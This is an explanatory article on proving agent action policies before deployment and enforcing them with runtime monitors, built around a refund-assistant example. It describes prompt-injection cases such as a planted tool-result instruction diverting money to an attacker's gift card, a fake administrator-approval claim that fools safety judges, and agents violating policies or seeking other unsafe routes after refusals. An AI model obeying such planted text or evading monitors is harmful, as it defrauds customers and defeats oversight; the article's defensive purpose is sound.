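# Formally verified policies for LLM agents: proof before deployment, action checks at run time

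## How a policy proved in advance can check an agent's actions

An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools (functions that look up an order, send an email or move money) and reading their results. A formally verified policy for an agent is code that decides which of the agent's actions may run, together with a mathematical proof that the code obeys stated safety rules. Developers write and prove the policy before they deploy the agent. While the agent runs, a separate component called the monitor intercepts every action the agent proposes, runs the policy on it, and allows or refuses it. The method combines an old idea from computer security, checking each action before it runs, with formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct.

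### From a request to a tool call

Take a refund assistant in an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The language model receives this message along with the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools, each with its name and arguments. One of them is refund(order, amount, destination). The model can only produce text, but when that text has the form of a structured request, such as

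`refund(order=5127, amount=40, destination=card_0931)`

the surrounding software runs the named function with those arguments. That request is a tool call. Its result goes back to the model as more text, and the model writes the next step. So the model never touches the money itself. Ordinary software sits between it and the payment system, and a check can sit there too.

The shop has two requirements, which are rules for the agent's behaviour stated in ordinary language. Rule A caps refunds to one customer at 100 euros a day. Rule B allows refunds only to the original payment method.

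Checking either rule takes more information than the call itself contains. Rule B requires the payment record for the order, and Rule A requires the history (the record of earlier calls, results and approvals), because three small refunds on different orders may add up to more than 100 euros. Many existing defences use less information than this. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), typical rules block a payment above a set amount or require a user prompt before any deletion, and they check only the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session. A limit of 100 euros per call would allow five refunds of 90 euros to the same customer in one afternoon.

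### Why instructions in the prompt do not bind the agent

Putting both rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, is easy but does not enforce them. The prompt only influences what the model writes next. If the model writes a forbidden call anyway, the prompt cannot stop the software from running it.

Agents violate policies often enough to matter, even without an attacker. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, with the airline's policy in its prompt. The agent made 353 calls that changed something in the booking system, and 234 of them (66.3 per cent) violated the policy. Under a more lenient reading of the clause on customer confirmation, the share falls to 36.8 per cent. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) counted far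 fewer violations on the same benchmark. They found at least 33 forbidden calls that ran and changed data, in 28 conversations, across five Qwen models. The two groups used different models and formalised the rules differently, so neither count gives a general error rate. Either would worry a business that pays out real money, especially because the tools in such an environment may carry out a forbidden call without any error message.

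Attackers can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in its input, often inside a document or a tool result, to make it follow their instructions. This works because the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the database fields all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should not. Sankar and colleagues illustrate this with a retail agent handling an exchange. An instruction planted in a tool result makes the agent bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. In the refund shop, a note on an order could likewise supply a new "destination" for the money.

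*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 injection attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent depending on the model. Attackers could see the full conversation, which made success easier, but they also had to conceal what the agent had done, which made it harder. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training than on its raw capability. Training does lower the success rate, and a developer should want a robust model, but even at 0.5 per cent about one attempt in 200 succeeds, and an attacker who has found a shop's refund assistant can try that many times.

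A proof has to cover something smaller than the model, because proving that the model itself will never write a forbidden call is infeasible. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) explains that formal verification of neural networks is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases efficiently) and that modern language models are too large to verify exhaustively.

### Proof before deployment, checks at run time

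The policy is that smaller object. The work on it falls into two stages.

Offline, before deployment, the developers turn each requirement into a specification, a formal statement against which they can prove a policy. Write *T* for the sum that the shop has already refunded today to the customer who placed the order. The specification for Rule A is then that the policy may allow a refund only if

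*amount* > 0 and *T* + *amount* ≤ 100.

Without the first condition, a "refund" of minus 500 euros would pass and lower the day's total, making room for more refunds. For Rule B, the policy may allow a refund only if *destination* equals the payment method on record for the order. Next, the developers, or a language model working for them, write the policy, a function that takes the call and the relevant facts and returns "allow" or "refuse". They test it and then run a verifier on it, a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification for every permitted input.

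Suppose the programmer compared the amount with 100 and forgot about *T*. Tests with refunds of 40 and 150 euros both pass, since the policy allows the first and refuses the second. But the verifier cannot complete the proof, and a good one returns a counterexample, a concrete input on which the code breaks its specification, such as *T* = 80 and *amount* = 40. The programmer then fixes the function and runs the verifier again.

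At run time, a monitor runs the finished policy on each call the agent proposes. Say a customer has already received 60 euros today and the agent proposes refunding 40 more to the original card. The monitor holds the call, looks up the customer, the payment record and the day's total, and runs the policy. The new total would be exactly 100 euros, the daily limit, so the refund goes out and the monitor records it. If the agent then proposes refunding one more euro that day, the monitor refuses. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing, in which the monitor works out the state that the call would produce and discards that state if the policy forbids it.

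The agent supplies the order number, amount and destination, and it may have made a mistake or be following an attacker's instructions. Everything else has to come from trusted facts, which are data that the agent cannot write to. In Sankar and colleagues' system, for example, the software treats the call as untrusted and reads the facts from the shop's own database, so a planted note claiming that the customer has approved the payment does not affect the check.

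The work is split into two stages mostly because of time. A proof can be slow and may fail several times before it succeeds, but no customer is waiting for it, and the developers need it only once for each version of the policy. A check runs before every call, so it has to be quick. Sankar and colleagues check all their proofs when they build the policy and construct none during a conversation. Yu and colleagues' check takes microseconds. They also rebuilt a rival design in which a second language model reads the dialogue and judges every call that would change data, and the average simulation took 74 per cent longer.

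The proof can be done before deployment because it covers every permitted input. It applies to any later call the agent proposes, as long as nobody edits the policy. Not every system divides the work this way. Yu and colleagues mention one that translates rules into logical constraints and runs a solver on them at each call, so part of the reasoning happens while the customer waits.

Testing, formal verification and runtime monitoring are easy to confuse. Testing runs the policy on chosen inputs and compares the outcomes with the expected ones. Formal verification proves that the policy meets its specification on every permitted input, including those nobody thought to test. Runtime monitoring tracks the agent's actions and, in the form used here, stops a call before it breaks the policy.

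None of them replaces the others. As Koohestani points out, runtime verification can give strong guarantees about the execution that occurred but proves nothing about paths the system did not take, while a proof made before deployment rests on fixed assumptions that may stop holding once the agent is in use. A proved policy has no effect unless a monitor applies it to the agent's actions, and a monitor may enforce the programmer's mistake about *T* if its policy is unproved. Together, a proved policy and a monitor can ensure that no refund breaking Rule A or Rule B goes out, though they don't make the agent polite or competent. This guarantee depends on the specification capturing the rules, the facts being right and every refund passing through the monitor.

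### Where the idea comes from

The security half is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. The usual defence, a barrier around the machine, was useless against a malicious user with a legitimate account. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. An LLM agent presents much the same problem because it has legitimate access to the refund tool, so keeping strangers out of the payment system does not help.

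Anderson set three conditions that later designers still cite. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, programs must have no way around it (now known as complete mediation), and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a widely used operating system of the day, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was enough to disqualify it. A language model with billions of parameters is much further from meeting the size condition, but a policy can be quite short. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules covering 43 tools in retail, airline and telecom service in 583 lines, not counting the engine that runs the rules.

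In the 1972 report, Anderson also made an argument for proof that applies to today's practice of hiring people to attack AI systems. The Air Force had "tiger teams" that tried to break into its computers. Anderson observed that these attacks could reveal flaws, but that a system's security was still unknown after an attack failed. Likewise, a month of failed prompt injections doesn't establish that a refund assistant is secure.

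In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) defined execution monitoring as watching the steps of a running system and stopping it when it is about to violate a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way, whereas theorem provers analyse a program's text to learn about all its possible executions. The two-stage method uses a prover to analyse the policy and a monitor to watch the agent. Schneider also showed that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements whose every violation is visible after finitely many actions. Rules A and B qualify because a violation is visible as soon as the wrong refund goes out. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. To enforce this, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. To enforce Rule A, it has to remember a running total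 for each customer.

A more closely related method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) computed a "shield" in advance from a rough model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or lets it choose and corrects the action only if it is unsafe. Either way, the guarantee does not depend on the learner's inner workings. This makes the approach attractive for language models, whose inner workings nobody can verify.

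Shielding is harder than enforcing a refund policy. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must rule out positions from which a fall has become unavoidable, and it needs the model of the environment to identify them. A refund policy can check each call as it arrives, without predicting what happens next, because refusing a refund leaves the day's total unchanged.

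### VeriGuard and the systems after it

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), published by a group at Google in October 2025, sets out the full sequence for LLM agents. It starts from a security request in ordinary language, for example that the agent must not send emails outside the company. A language model drafts a policy as a Python function, along with a contract consisting of a precondition that must hold before the code runs and a postcondition that must hold after it. The system then asks the user about anything ambiguous in the request, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. Next it runs automatically generated tests, which take less work than a proof. Finally Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that whenever the function starts with the precondition true, it finishes with the postcondition true. If the proof fails, the error goes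 back to the language model for another draft, up to a fixed number of rounds. The finished policy then checks the agent's actions at run time. The proof does not cover two steps that rely on language models. The first is drafting the contract, so a person still has to confirm that it matches what the user meant. The second is reading the agent's data at run time to fill in the policy's arguments, and if those are wrong, even a proved function can give the wrong answer.

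Later systems keep the two stages but implement them differently. Sankar and colleagues write and prove their policies in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) use Lean for agents that run arbitrary shell commands. *Agenra* (2026) offers a policy language with a verified core for decisions that depend on earlier events, and *ActGov* (2026) checks each candidate call against formally verified policies. Yu and colleagues use simpler static checks of the rules instead of a prover. Several of these systems keep a history, which rules like A require. This addresses a weakness that Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) identified in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, their survey of 38 studies up to May 2026. They found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, but that its guarantees covered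 only single steps or short stretches of behaviour.

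## Deciding which requirements an action check can enforce

Rules A and B suit an action check. Each has an exact meaning and concerns one tool, and the shop's own records contain the facts needed to apply it. The rest of a real list is usually less tidy. Suppose the shop's manager also wants the following from the refund assistant:

- It looks up an order before refunding it.
- It eventually confirms every refund by email.
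- It answers every customer within two minutes.
- It sends no personal data to addresses outside the company.
- It never does anything unsafe.

A monitor can enforce some of these exactly and others only in a changed form. The developers should find out which before they write a specification, because a verifier only compares code with a specification. It gives no warning that refusing calls could never achieve what the manager wanted. They can put each requirement through five steps:

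1. Imagine the record of a run and decide whether the assistant broke the requirement. If two careful readers could disagree, rewrite the requirement first.
2. Find the tool call that does the damage. If there is none, because the harm lies in what the assistant writes to the customer, a check on tool calls will not reach it.
3. Ask whether the requirement is broken beyond repair once that call has run. If a later action could still put things right, refusing calls cannot enforce the requirement as it stands.
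4. Check that refusing the call really prevents the violation.
5. List the facts that the decision needs. Facts from a database or from the history allow an exact check, while a fact that somebody has to judge brings an error rate with it.

"Never does anything unsafe" fails at step 1, and such requirements are common. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. They found that 61 per cent had no stated requirements for the agent's behaviour, and another 24 per cent had only goals with undefined terms, such as an instruction to decline questions about "private" information. They then examined three benchmarks with checkable rules, each for an agent with a narrow job. Ordinary program checks could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements, and 95 per cent of those needed only a simple check, mostly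 validation of the call. This is encouraging for a shop with a short list of tools, but the enforceable share is probably lower for a list of requirements that nobody has edited yet.

Sankar and colleagues also had to leave part of their benchmark's written policies out of the formal version, which covers only the rules that a tool check can enforce. They used a language model as a judge to estimate violations of the other rules, and they treat its verdicts as an approximate measure.

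### When a violation becomes final

Step 3 can be stated precisely. A trace is the sequence of actions in a run, and a prefix is any opening part of a trace. A requirement divides all possible traces into permitted and forbidden ones. A prefix is bad if every trace that starts with it is forbidden. A requirement is a safety property if every forbidden trace has a finite bad prefix.

Under Rule A, a refund of 60 euros followed by one of 50 to the same customer on the same day is a bad prefix, because nothing the assistant does afterwards can undo the breach. The refund of 60 alone is a good prefix. The confirmation requirement has no bad prefixes, because an assistant that has paid but not yet sent the email could always send it as the next action. Only a run that goes on forever without the email breaks the requirement.

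Schneider showed that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) summarise this result as two conditions. The sequence of actions in a run must be enough to tell whether the run complies, and a run that complies must not be in violation at any earlier point. The confirmation requirement fails the second condition, because a run that eventually complies is in violation between the payment and the email.

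A monitor cannot exactly enforce the ban on personal data if the manager means that outsiders should learn nothing about customers from the assistant's emails. Schneider points out that information flow in this sense depends on more than one run. To know whether an email reveals something about a customer's address, one has to know what it would have contained had the address been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as that the assistant sends nothing outside the company after it has read a customer record. Any monitor that enforces a stricter safety property also enforces the looser requirement, but it refuses some harmless emails.

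The two-minute deadline is a safety property, because a violation is final once the two minutes are over. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because time passes even when the monitor refuses calls. Schneider discusses the same difficulty for a system that must not deny anyone a resource for more than a set number of seconds. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program. The shop would do better to handle its deadline outside the policy, for example with a timer that passes the conversation to a member of staff.

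It also follows from Schneider's analysis that monitors running in tandem enforce all their requirements at once, so the developers can sort and formalise the requirements one at a time.

### Monitors that hold actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) sets two standards for a monitor. It is sound if every run it lets through obeys the requirement, and transparent if it preserves every run that already obeys it. Both are needed because a monitor that refuses everything may be sound but is useless, while one that allows everything is transparent but protects nobody. The paper proves that monitors that can only accept an action or halt the program can meet both standards for exactly those safety properties where a program can decide whether a finite run complies and where doing nothing is permitted.

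Their main result concerns a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress actions and insert them later. To enforce the confirmation requirement, it would hold back the refund request while reporting to the assistant that the refund had succeeded. Once the assistant asked to send the email, the monitor would release both the refund request and the email. If the assistant never asked, no money would move and the requirement would hold.

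Edit automata can use this method to enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, again provided that a program can decide compliance and that doing nothing is permitted. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so the run must keep returning to compliance. Renewal properties include every safety property, as well as the rule that all work happens in completed transactions, which is not always a safety property.

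Even this stronger monitor has limits, because some requirements, such as "every opened resource is eventually closed", are not renewal properties. A program can keep opening a new resource before closing the last one. Each resource is eventually closed, but after the first step there is never a point at which all of them are closed. The same would happen in the shop if each refund needed its own confirmation email and a new refund always began before the previous email went out.

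For agents, a more serious limit is that the monitor can simulate an action only if nothing external has to respond to it. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether to send it.

### Why refusals cannot guarantee a confirmation

Many tool calls have effects that can't be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows what a monitor can still enforce in that case. It is a preprint, but the proof of its first theorem is short enough to follow here.

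Ray's monitor decides on each call before it runs. It may use the proposed call, the history of calls that took effect, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the facts. The theorem assumes that those answers are correct. The monitor's memory consists of a finite set of states, a few registers for values such as a customer's name, and counters, including one for each customer if necessary. According to Theorem 1, such a monitor can enforce a requirement soundly and transparently if and only if the requirement is a safety property and a machine with this kind of memory can recognise its good prefixes. (The requirement must also permit at least one trace.)

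The "if" direction shows how to build the monitor. The monitor runs the machine that recognises good prefixes alongside the agent. Whenever the next call would make the prefix bad, the monitor refuses the call and leaves the machine in its current state. The calls that run never form a bad prefix, so the monitor is sound. A compliant run never reaches a bad prefix, so the monitor never interferes with it and is also transparent. The refund policy works this way, with the day's total as the machine's state.

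For the "only if" direction, suppose that a monitor soundly and transparently enforces a requirement that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden endless run has no bad prefix, so each of its prefixes also begins some permitted run. The monitor decides each step using only the calls up to that point, so refusing any step of the forbidden run would also mean refusing it in a permitted run, which would violate transparency. The monitor therefore allows the whole forbidden run, which contradicts soundness. The claim about memory holds because the monitor can also check a sequence of calls. If it rejects a sequence at the first refusal, it accepts exactly the good prefixes.

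The requirement "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" shows the problem. If the monitor refuses a payment the assistant proposes, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have come next. If it allows the payment and the assistant then stops, the money is gone and no confirmation follows. Ray also shows that neither replacing the call with a different one nor deciding at random makes any further requirements enforceable. An edit automaton would hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but that is impossible when the payment has to take effect at once.

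The developers therefore have to change the requirement. If the confirmation may come first, "no refund without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property. If it has to come afterwards, the monitor can refuse a second refund until the assistant has confirmed the first, which leaves at most one refund unconfirmed. Schneider has a similar rule for a seller: once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver. Neither rule prevents the seller or the assistant from stopping altogether. If the email must go out, the safest course is to have the refund tool send it, so that the assistant has no separate step to omit.

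### Checking whether a rule set can refuse anything

A developer will also want to know whether a set of rules can ever refuse a call, since one that never does probably contains a mistake. Ray shows that no program can answer this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so answering the question would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is undecidable. A monitor can still enforce these rules call by call, but the developer has no general way to check beforehand whether they can ever refuse one.

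Most business rules can avoid this. Ray describes a restricted language in which counters only rise and each comparison is between one counter, plus the amount in the current call if needed, and a fixed number. Rules about one customer never use another customer's counter. In this language, a program can always find the answer. The memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, but the search may take a long time.

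Two simplifications make this possible. Rule A's limit is 100 euros, so totals of 101 and 5,000 have the same effect. In whole euros, the program has to consider only 102 cases: each total from 0 to 100, and "more than 100". Customers also do not affect each other's totals, so the program can examine one customer instead of all of them. The language can express caps per recipient, daily quotas (if a trusted clock supplies the date), authentication before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes permission. It cannot express a rule that lowers the day's total when a refund bounces, because counters in the language cannot decrease.

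### Requirements that depend on a judgement

The shop can look up or calculate every fact used so far, but it can't do that for whether a text "contains personal data". One of Ray's examples forbids emailing such a text to anyone who is not on an approved list. The monitor can check the list directly, but it needs a judge for the text, usually a classifier or another language model. The judge reads the text and returns a score, and the monitor blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold. If the judge misses a home address, the email goes out even though the policy has been proved.

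Some systems that appear rule-based also rely on such judgements. According to Yu and colleagues, ShieldAgent extracts verifiable rules from policy documents but uses a language model to reason over them at run time.

A judge's miss rate is the share of forbidden calls that it lets through. Its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted calls that it flags, and each of those becomes a false refusal. Take 1,000 calls of which 20 are forbidden, and a judge with a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. On average,

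- 20 × 0.05 = 1 forbidden call gets through, and
- 980 × 0.10 = 98 permitted calls meet a false refusal.

The monitor also correctly refuses 19 forbidden calls, so 98 of its 117 refusals (84 per cent) are mistakes, because permitted calls are so much more common than forbidden ones. It admits one of the 20 forbidden calls on average, but the actual number varies. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the monitor admits at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

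Doing the lookups first reduces false refusals. If 900 of the permitted calls are emails to approved recipients, the monitor can allow them without using the judge. The judge then assesses only the other 80 permitted calls, and the expected number of false refusals falls from 98 to 8.

Raising the threshold reduces false refusals but increases misses. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that, for any given information, there is a lowest possible false-refusal rate at each miss rate, which no combination of judges or extra code can beat. Developers can improve on it only by supplying new, relevant information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from a tool result.

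A judge's error rates also depend heavily on the kind of violation. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta. On a curated set of tool calls, it missed 15 per cent of the violations, with a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent. On instructions taken from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, it missed 46 per cent at about the same false-alarm rate. In the example above, it would let through about nine forbidden calls instead of one. The AgentDojo instructions were tested without the conversation around them, so the rates would differ in real use, but a shop still cannot rely on error rates from someone else's test.

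### A statistical certificate for the judge

Developers can use conformal calibration to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. They collect *n* examples of forbidden calls, have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerated miss rate *δ*, they set the threshold at the score with rank (*n* + 1) × *δ*, rounded down. A new forbidden call is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the probability that it scores below the threshold is at most *δ*. With 99 examples and a tolerated miss rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

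To cover a conversation of up to *H* calls, Ray divides *δ* by *H*, which keeps the chance that any forbidden call gets through during the conversation at or below *δ*. For ten calls and the same 99 examples, the rank is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, which rounds down to zero, so the procedure refuses every call. The developers would need at least 199 examples to get a usable threshold. Calibrating on whole conversations avoids the division but requires a collection of conversations that resembles those in actual use.

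This certificate is much weaker than a proof. It holds on average over possible calibration sets and conversations, and it does not limit false refusals. It also assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the collected forbidden calls together with those made in use would not change their joint probability distribution.

In Ray's tests on AgentDojo, with only 35 violations to divide between calibration and testing, a 5 per cent target gave all 23 judges a threshold that refused every request. At 10 per cent, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, missed about 1 per cent of violations but refused 78 per cent of permitted requests.

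Attackers have an incentive to break the exchangeability assumption. Ray added a 16-token claim of prior approval by an administrator to the text each judge reads. At a fixed threshold, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges, and Gemma's rose from 23 to 80 per cent. There was no clear effect on the other three, two of which are Claude models.

Ray's bound for this situation adds *H* times the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause. Testing a few attacks gives only a lower limit on that increase, but the bound requires an upper limit. Rules A and B do not have this weakness, because their checks do not use the judge.

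### When refusals change what the agent does next

Recorded runs without a monitor are also a poor guide because they don't show how the agent reacts to a refusal. Ray illustrates this with two imaginary systems that behave identically until a call is refused, so no one could tell them apart from unmonitored runs, however many were recorded. After a refusal, one system stops safely, while the other may propose a new forbidden call. The judge has the same error rates on both, but keeping the second system safe takes more refusals.

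Ray also ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo attack scenarios, with and without a judge checking its calls. Attacks succeeded in 45 scenarios without a judge and in 4 with a strict one. But the strict judge refused 78 per cent of all calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

In a second comparison, over 389 matched scenarios, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For a more lenient judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge as proof that refusals push the agent onto new paths. That is plausible, but some of these attacks may have succeeded by chance, since the number of successful attacks on the unmonitored agent fell from 45 to 38 when Ray reran the same 389 scenarios.

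Dantas and colleagues describe a more extreme case from a study of customer-service agents. Even when 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents in most settings completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication of this single study.

Retries matter less when the check is exact. If a policy covers every route to a refund, the same rule applies to each attempt, so an agent can't get around it by retrying. With a judge, each reworded attempt is another chance to get a forbidden action approved. Developers who need a judge should therefore measure it in live test runs with refusals switched on.

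### Sorting the list

How much history a rule needs affects the later choice of formal language. Hong and colleagues found that simple checks cover most enforceable requirements, but ordering rules can account for many of the refusals. On τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues' monitor stopped 1,702 calls. In 411 of them, the agent had skipped a required earlier step, usually authenticating the customer or reading the relevant record. Of those 411 calls, 164 were stopped only by two rules that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

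The harms at the other end of the list involve no tool call. An assistant that promises a customer a refund the shop does not owe, or types another customer's address into the chat, has only produced text. The shop could send chat replies through a tool so that the monitor can intercept them, but it would again need a judge to assess their content.

| Kind of requirement | Example in the refund shop | What the monitor needs | What refusing calls can achieve |
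|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call rule | Refund only to the original payment method | The call and the payment record | Exact enforcement |
| Running total | At most 100 euros per customer per day | A total for each customer and a trusted date | Exact enforcement |
| Ordering rule | Look up an order before refunding it | The history of earlier calls | Exact enforcement if the required step comes first; "eventually confirm" needs rewriting |
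| Data-flow rule | No customer data to outside addresses | A record of what the agent has read | Exact enforcement of a stricter rule, such as no outside email after reading a customer record |
| Judgement rule | No personal data in the text of an email | A judge with measured error rates | Fewer violations, with some misses and false refusals |
| Harm in the agent's text | A false promise in the chat | A separate check on the text | Nothing, because there is no tool call to refuse |

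## Turning written rules into a specification and a policy

The shop's list now holds only requirements that a monitor can enforce, but they are still written in ordinary language. Rule A caps refunds to one customer at 100 euros a day, but that wording is not precise enough to program.

### Settling what the rule means

A programmer who writes Rule A has to answer at least four questions, and each answer changes which refunds go out.

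| Question | A case where the answer matters | The shop's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cap apply per customer or per order? | A customer returns two kettles from separate orders, at 80 euros each | Per customer, so the policy refuses the second refund that day |
| When does a day begin? | A customer in Lisbon receives 70 euros at 22:45 and asks for 70 more at 23:15, which is after midnight in Berlin | At midnight in Berlin, where the shop is, so both refunds go out |
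| Do failed refunds count? | The bank returns a refund of 60 euros because the card has expired | No. The shop subtracts the amount once the bank reports the failure |
| May a refund reach the cap exactly? | A customer returns a toaster that cost 100 euros | Yes |

The manager has to make these decisions because the programmer can't know what the shop wants. The decisions also have technical consequences. For example, if Rule A subtracts failed refunds, it can no longer be written in Ray's restricted language, and the shop loses the automatic check on whether its rules can ever refuse a call.

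With the answers in hand, *T* has a full definition. It is the sum of all refunds to the customer that the monitor has allowed since midnight in Berlin, minus those that the bank has reported as failed. Rule A then becomes: the policy allows a refund exactly when

*amount* > 0 and *T* + *amount* ≤ 100.

The earlier version used "only if" instead of "exactly when", so a policy that refuses every refund would satisfy it. Proving that a policy meets that version would therefore not rule out false refusals. The shop also has Rule B, so its complete specification is that the policy allows a refund exactly when the conditions of both rules hold.

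Carefully written policies also contain ambiguities like these. Yu and colleagues had a second language model judge a sample of 160 calls from the τ²-bench benchmark and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. The two disagreed on 77 calls. The judge got the facts wrong in 30 of these, but 43 depended on how one reads the clause on customer confirmation. In 24 cases the question was whether a single "yes" covers several announced changes, and in 19 it was whether the agent must list the details before the customer agrees.

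### From a request to code and constraints

VeriGuard, by Miculicich and colleagues, automates much of this work. Its generator takes the request in ordinary language and a description of the agent, which covers the agent's task, the format of its inputs and outputs, and any context available at run time.

A first prompt asks a language model for the policy. The model returns a list of arguments that the policy needs, each with a name, type and description, followed by a Python function that returns true or false with a reason. For Rule A, the function might look like this:

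```python
def policy(arguments: dict) -> tuple[bool, str]:
    amount = arguments["amount"]
    total = arguments["refunded_today"]
    if total + amount <= 100:
        return True, "Within the daily limit."
    return False, "Over the daily limit."
```

The argument list matters as much as the code because VeriGuard's language model fills in the arguments at run time unless developers connect them to trusted facts. The shop should do this for `refunded_today`.

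Given the same two inputs in a separate prompt, the model writes the constraints as IF-THEN sentences that cover both allowed and refused calls. Here it might write "IF today's total plus the amount is at most 100, THEN allow the refund" and "IF it is more than 100, THEN refuse it".

The validator runs next, also in two steps. An analysis prompt checks for ambiguities, hidden assumptions, counterexamples and logical errors. In this example, it should produce a question about whether the cap applies per customer or per order, and flag that a refund of minus 500 euros would pass. The user answers, and a second prompt turns the answers into a list of requirements and a list of assumptions. Both lists go back to the generator, which rewrites the code and the constraints.

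The validator examines constraints written in English, which another prompt later translates into the notation of Nagini, the verifier. A user who approves the English constraints has therefore not seen the contract that Nagini will prove. After the first round, the constraint generator also receives the previous draft of the policy. If that draft contains a misreading of the request, the constraints can repeat it, and the proof will then succeed because the code and the contract are wrong in the same way.

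### When nobody answers the questions

VeriGuard can also run without a user. In this autonomous mode, a language model answers the validator's questions, recording a decision and a short justification for each. It takes the user's intent from the request and the technical limits from the agent's description.

But the request for Rule A does not mention orders or time zones, so the model has to fill in those details. It might well apply the cap per order, since the refund tool takes an order number. The code, the constraints and the generated tests would then all share that wrong assumption, so the tests would pass and the proof would succeed. No step would reveal that a customer with five orders could collect 500 euros in a day.

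In autonomous mode, the shop loses its only comparison of the policy with what the manager wanted. The recorded decisions make it easier for a person to make that comparison later, so autonomous mode is a reasonable way to draft a policy, but only if somebody reads the draft before deployment.

Letting the agent's own model write the policy while the agent is at work creates a further danger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this is circular, because a manipulated prompt could then cause the authorisation process itself to grant wider permissions. The remedies it discusses include showing the user a readable list of permissions to approve, narrow or reject, which requires the user's attention, and using templates approved in advance for common tasks. The refund shop can avoid most of the danger by generating its policy offline, from the manager's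 text alone, so that no customer message reaches the model that writes it.

Deriving a policy from each user's request can also fail because the request contains too little information. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, which derives policies this way, on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, and 16 of 288 attacks succeeded. All 16 occurred in tasks such as "pay the bill, like last month", where the user had not named the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request could not restrict it. Their own system took its rule from a standing document, which allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. That rule stopped the attacker's transfers however the user had phrased the request, but it also refused one legitimate payment, to an account whose number appeared only in the bill.

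### Compiling a whole policy document

A shop with two rules can discuss each of them at length, but an airline's policy has dozens of clauses. NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, compiles such a document in four passes:

1. PARSE splits the document into clauses and records which section each one comes from.
2. EXTRACT uses a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules. No other pass uses one.
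3. RESOLVE checks every candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and reports every repair and rejection.

A finished rule is a short record with an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a condition, and the original sentence. The condition must come from a closed vocabulary of 34 named conditions, which covers the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench. People prepare this vocabulary beforehand by writing the code that evaluates each condition and listing the arguments it reads and the tools that can satisfy it. For example, a lookup by email address can satisfy "the customer is authenticated".

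The model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from the closed vocabulary, and ordinary code then works out what type of rule this makes. An earlier version let the model write rules freely, and some candidates blocked exactly the case that the policy permitted. This kind of error disappeared once the model was limited to the closed vocabulary.

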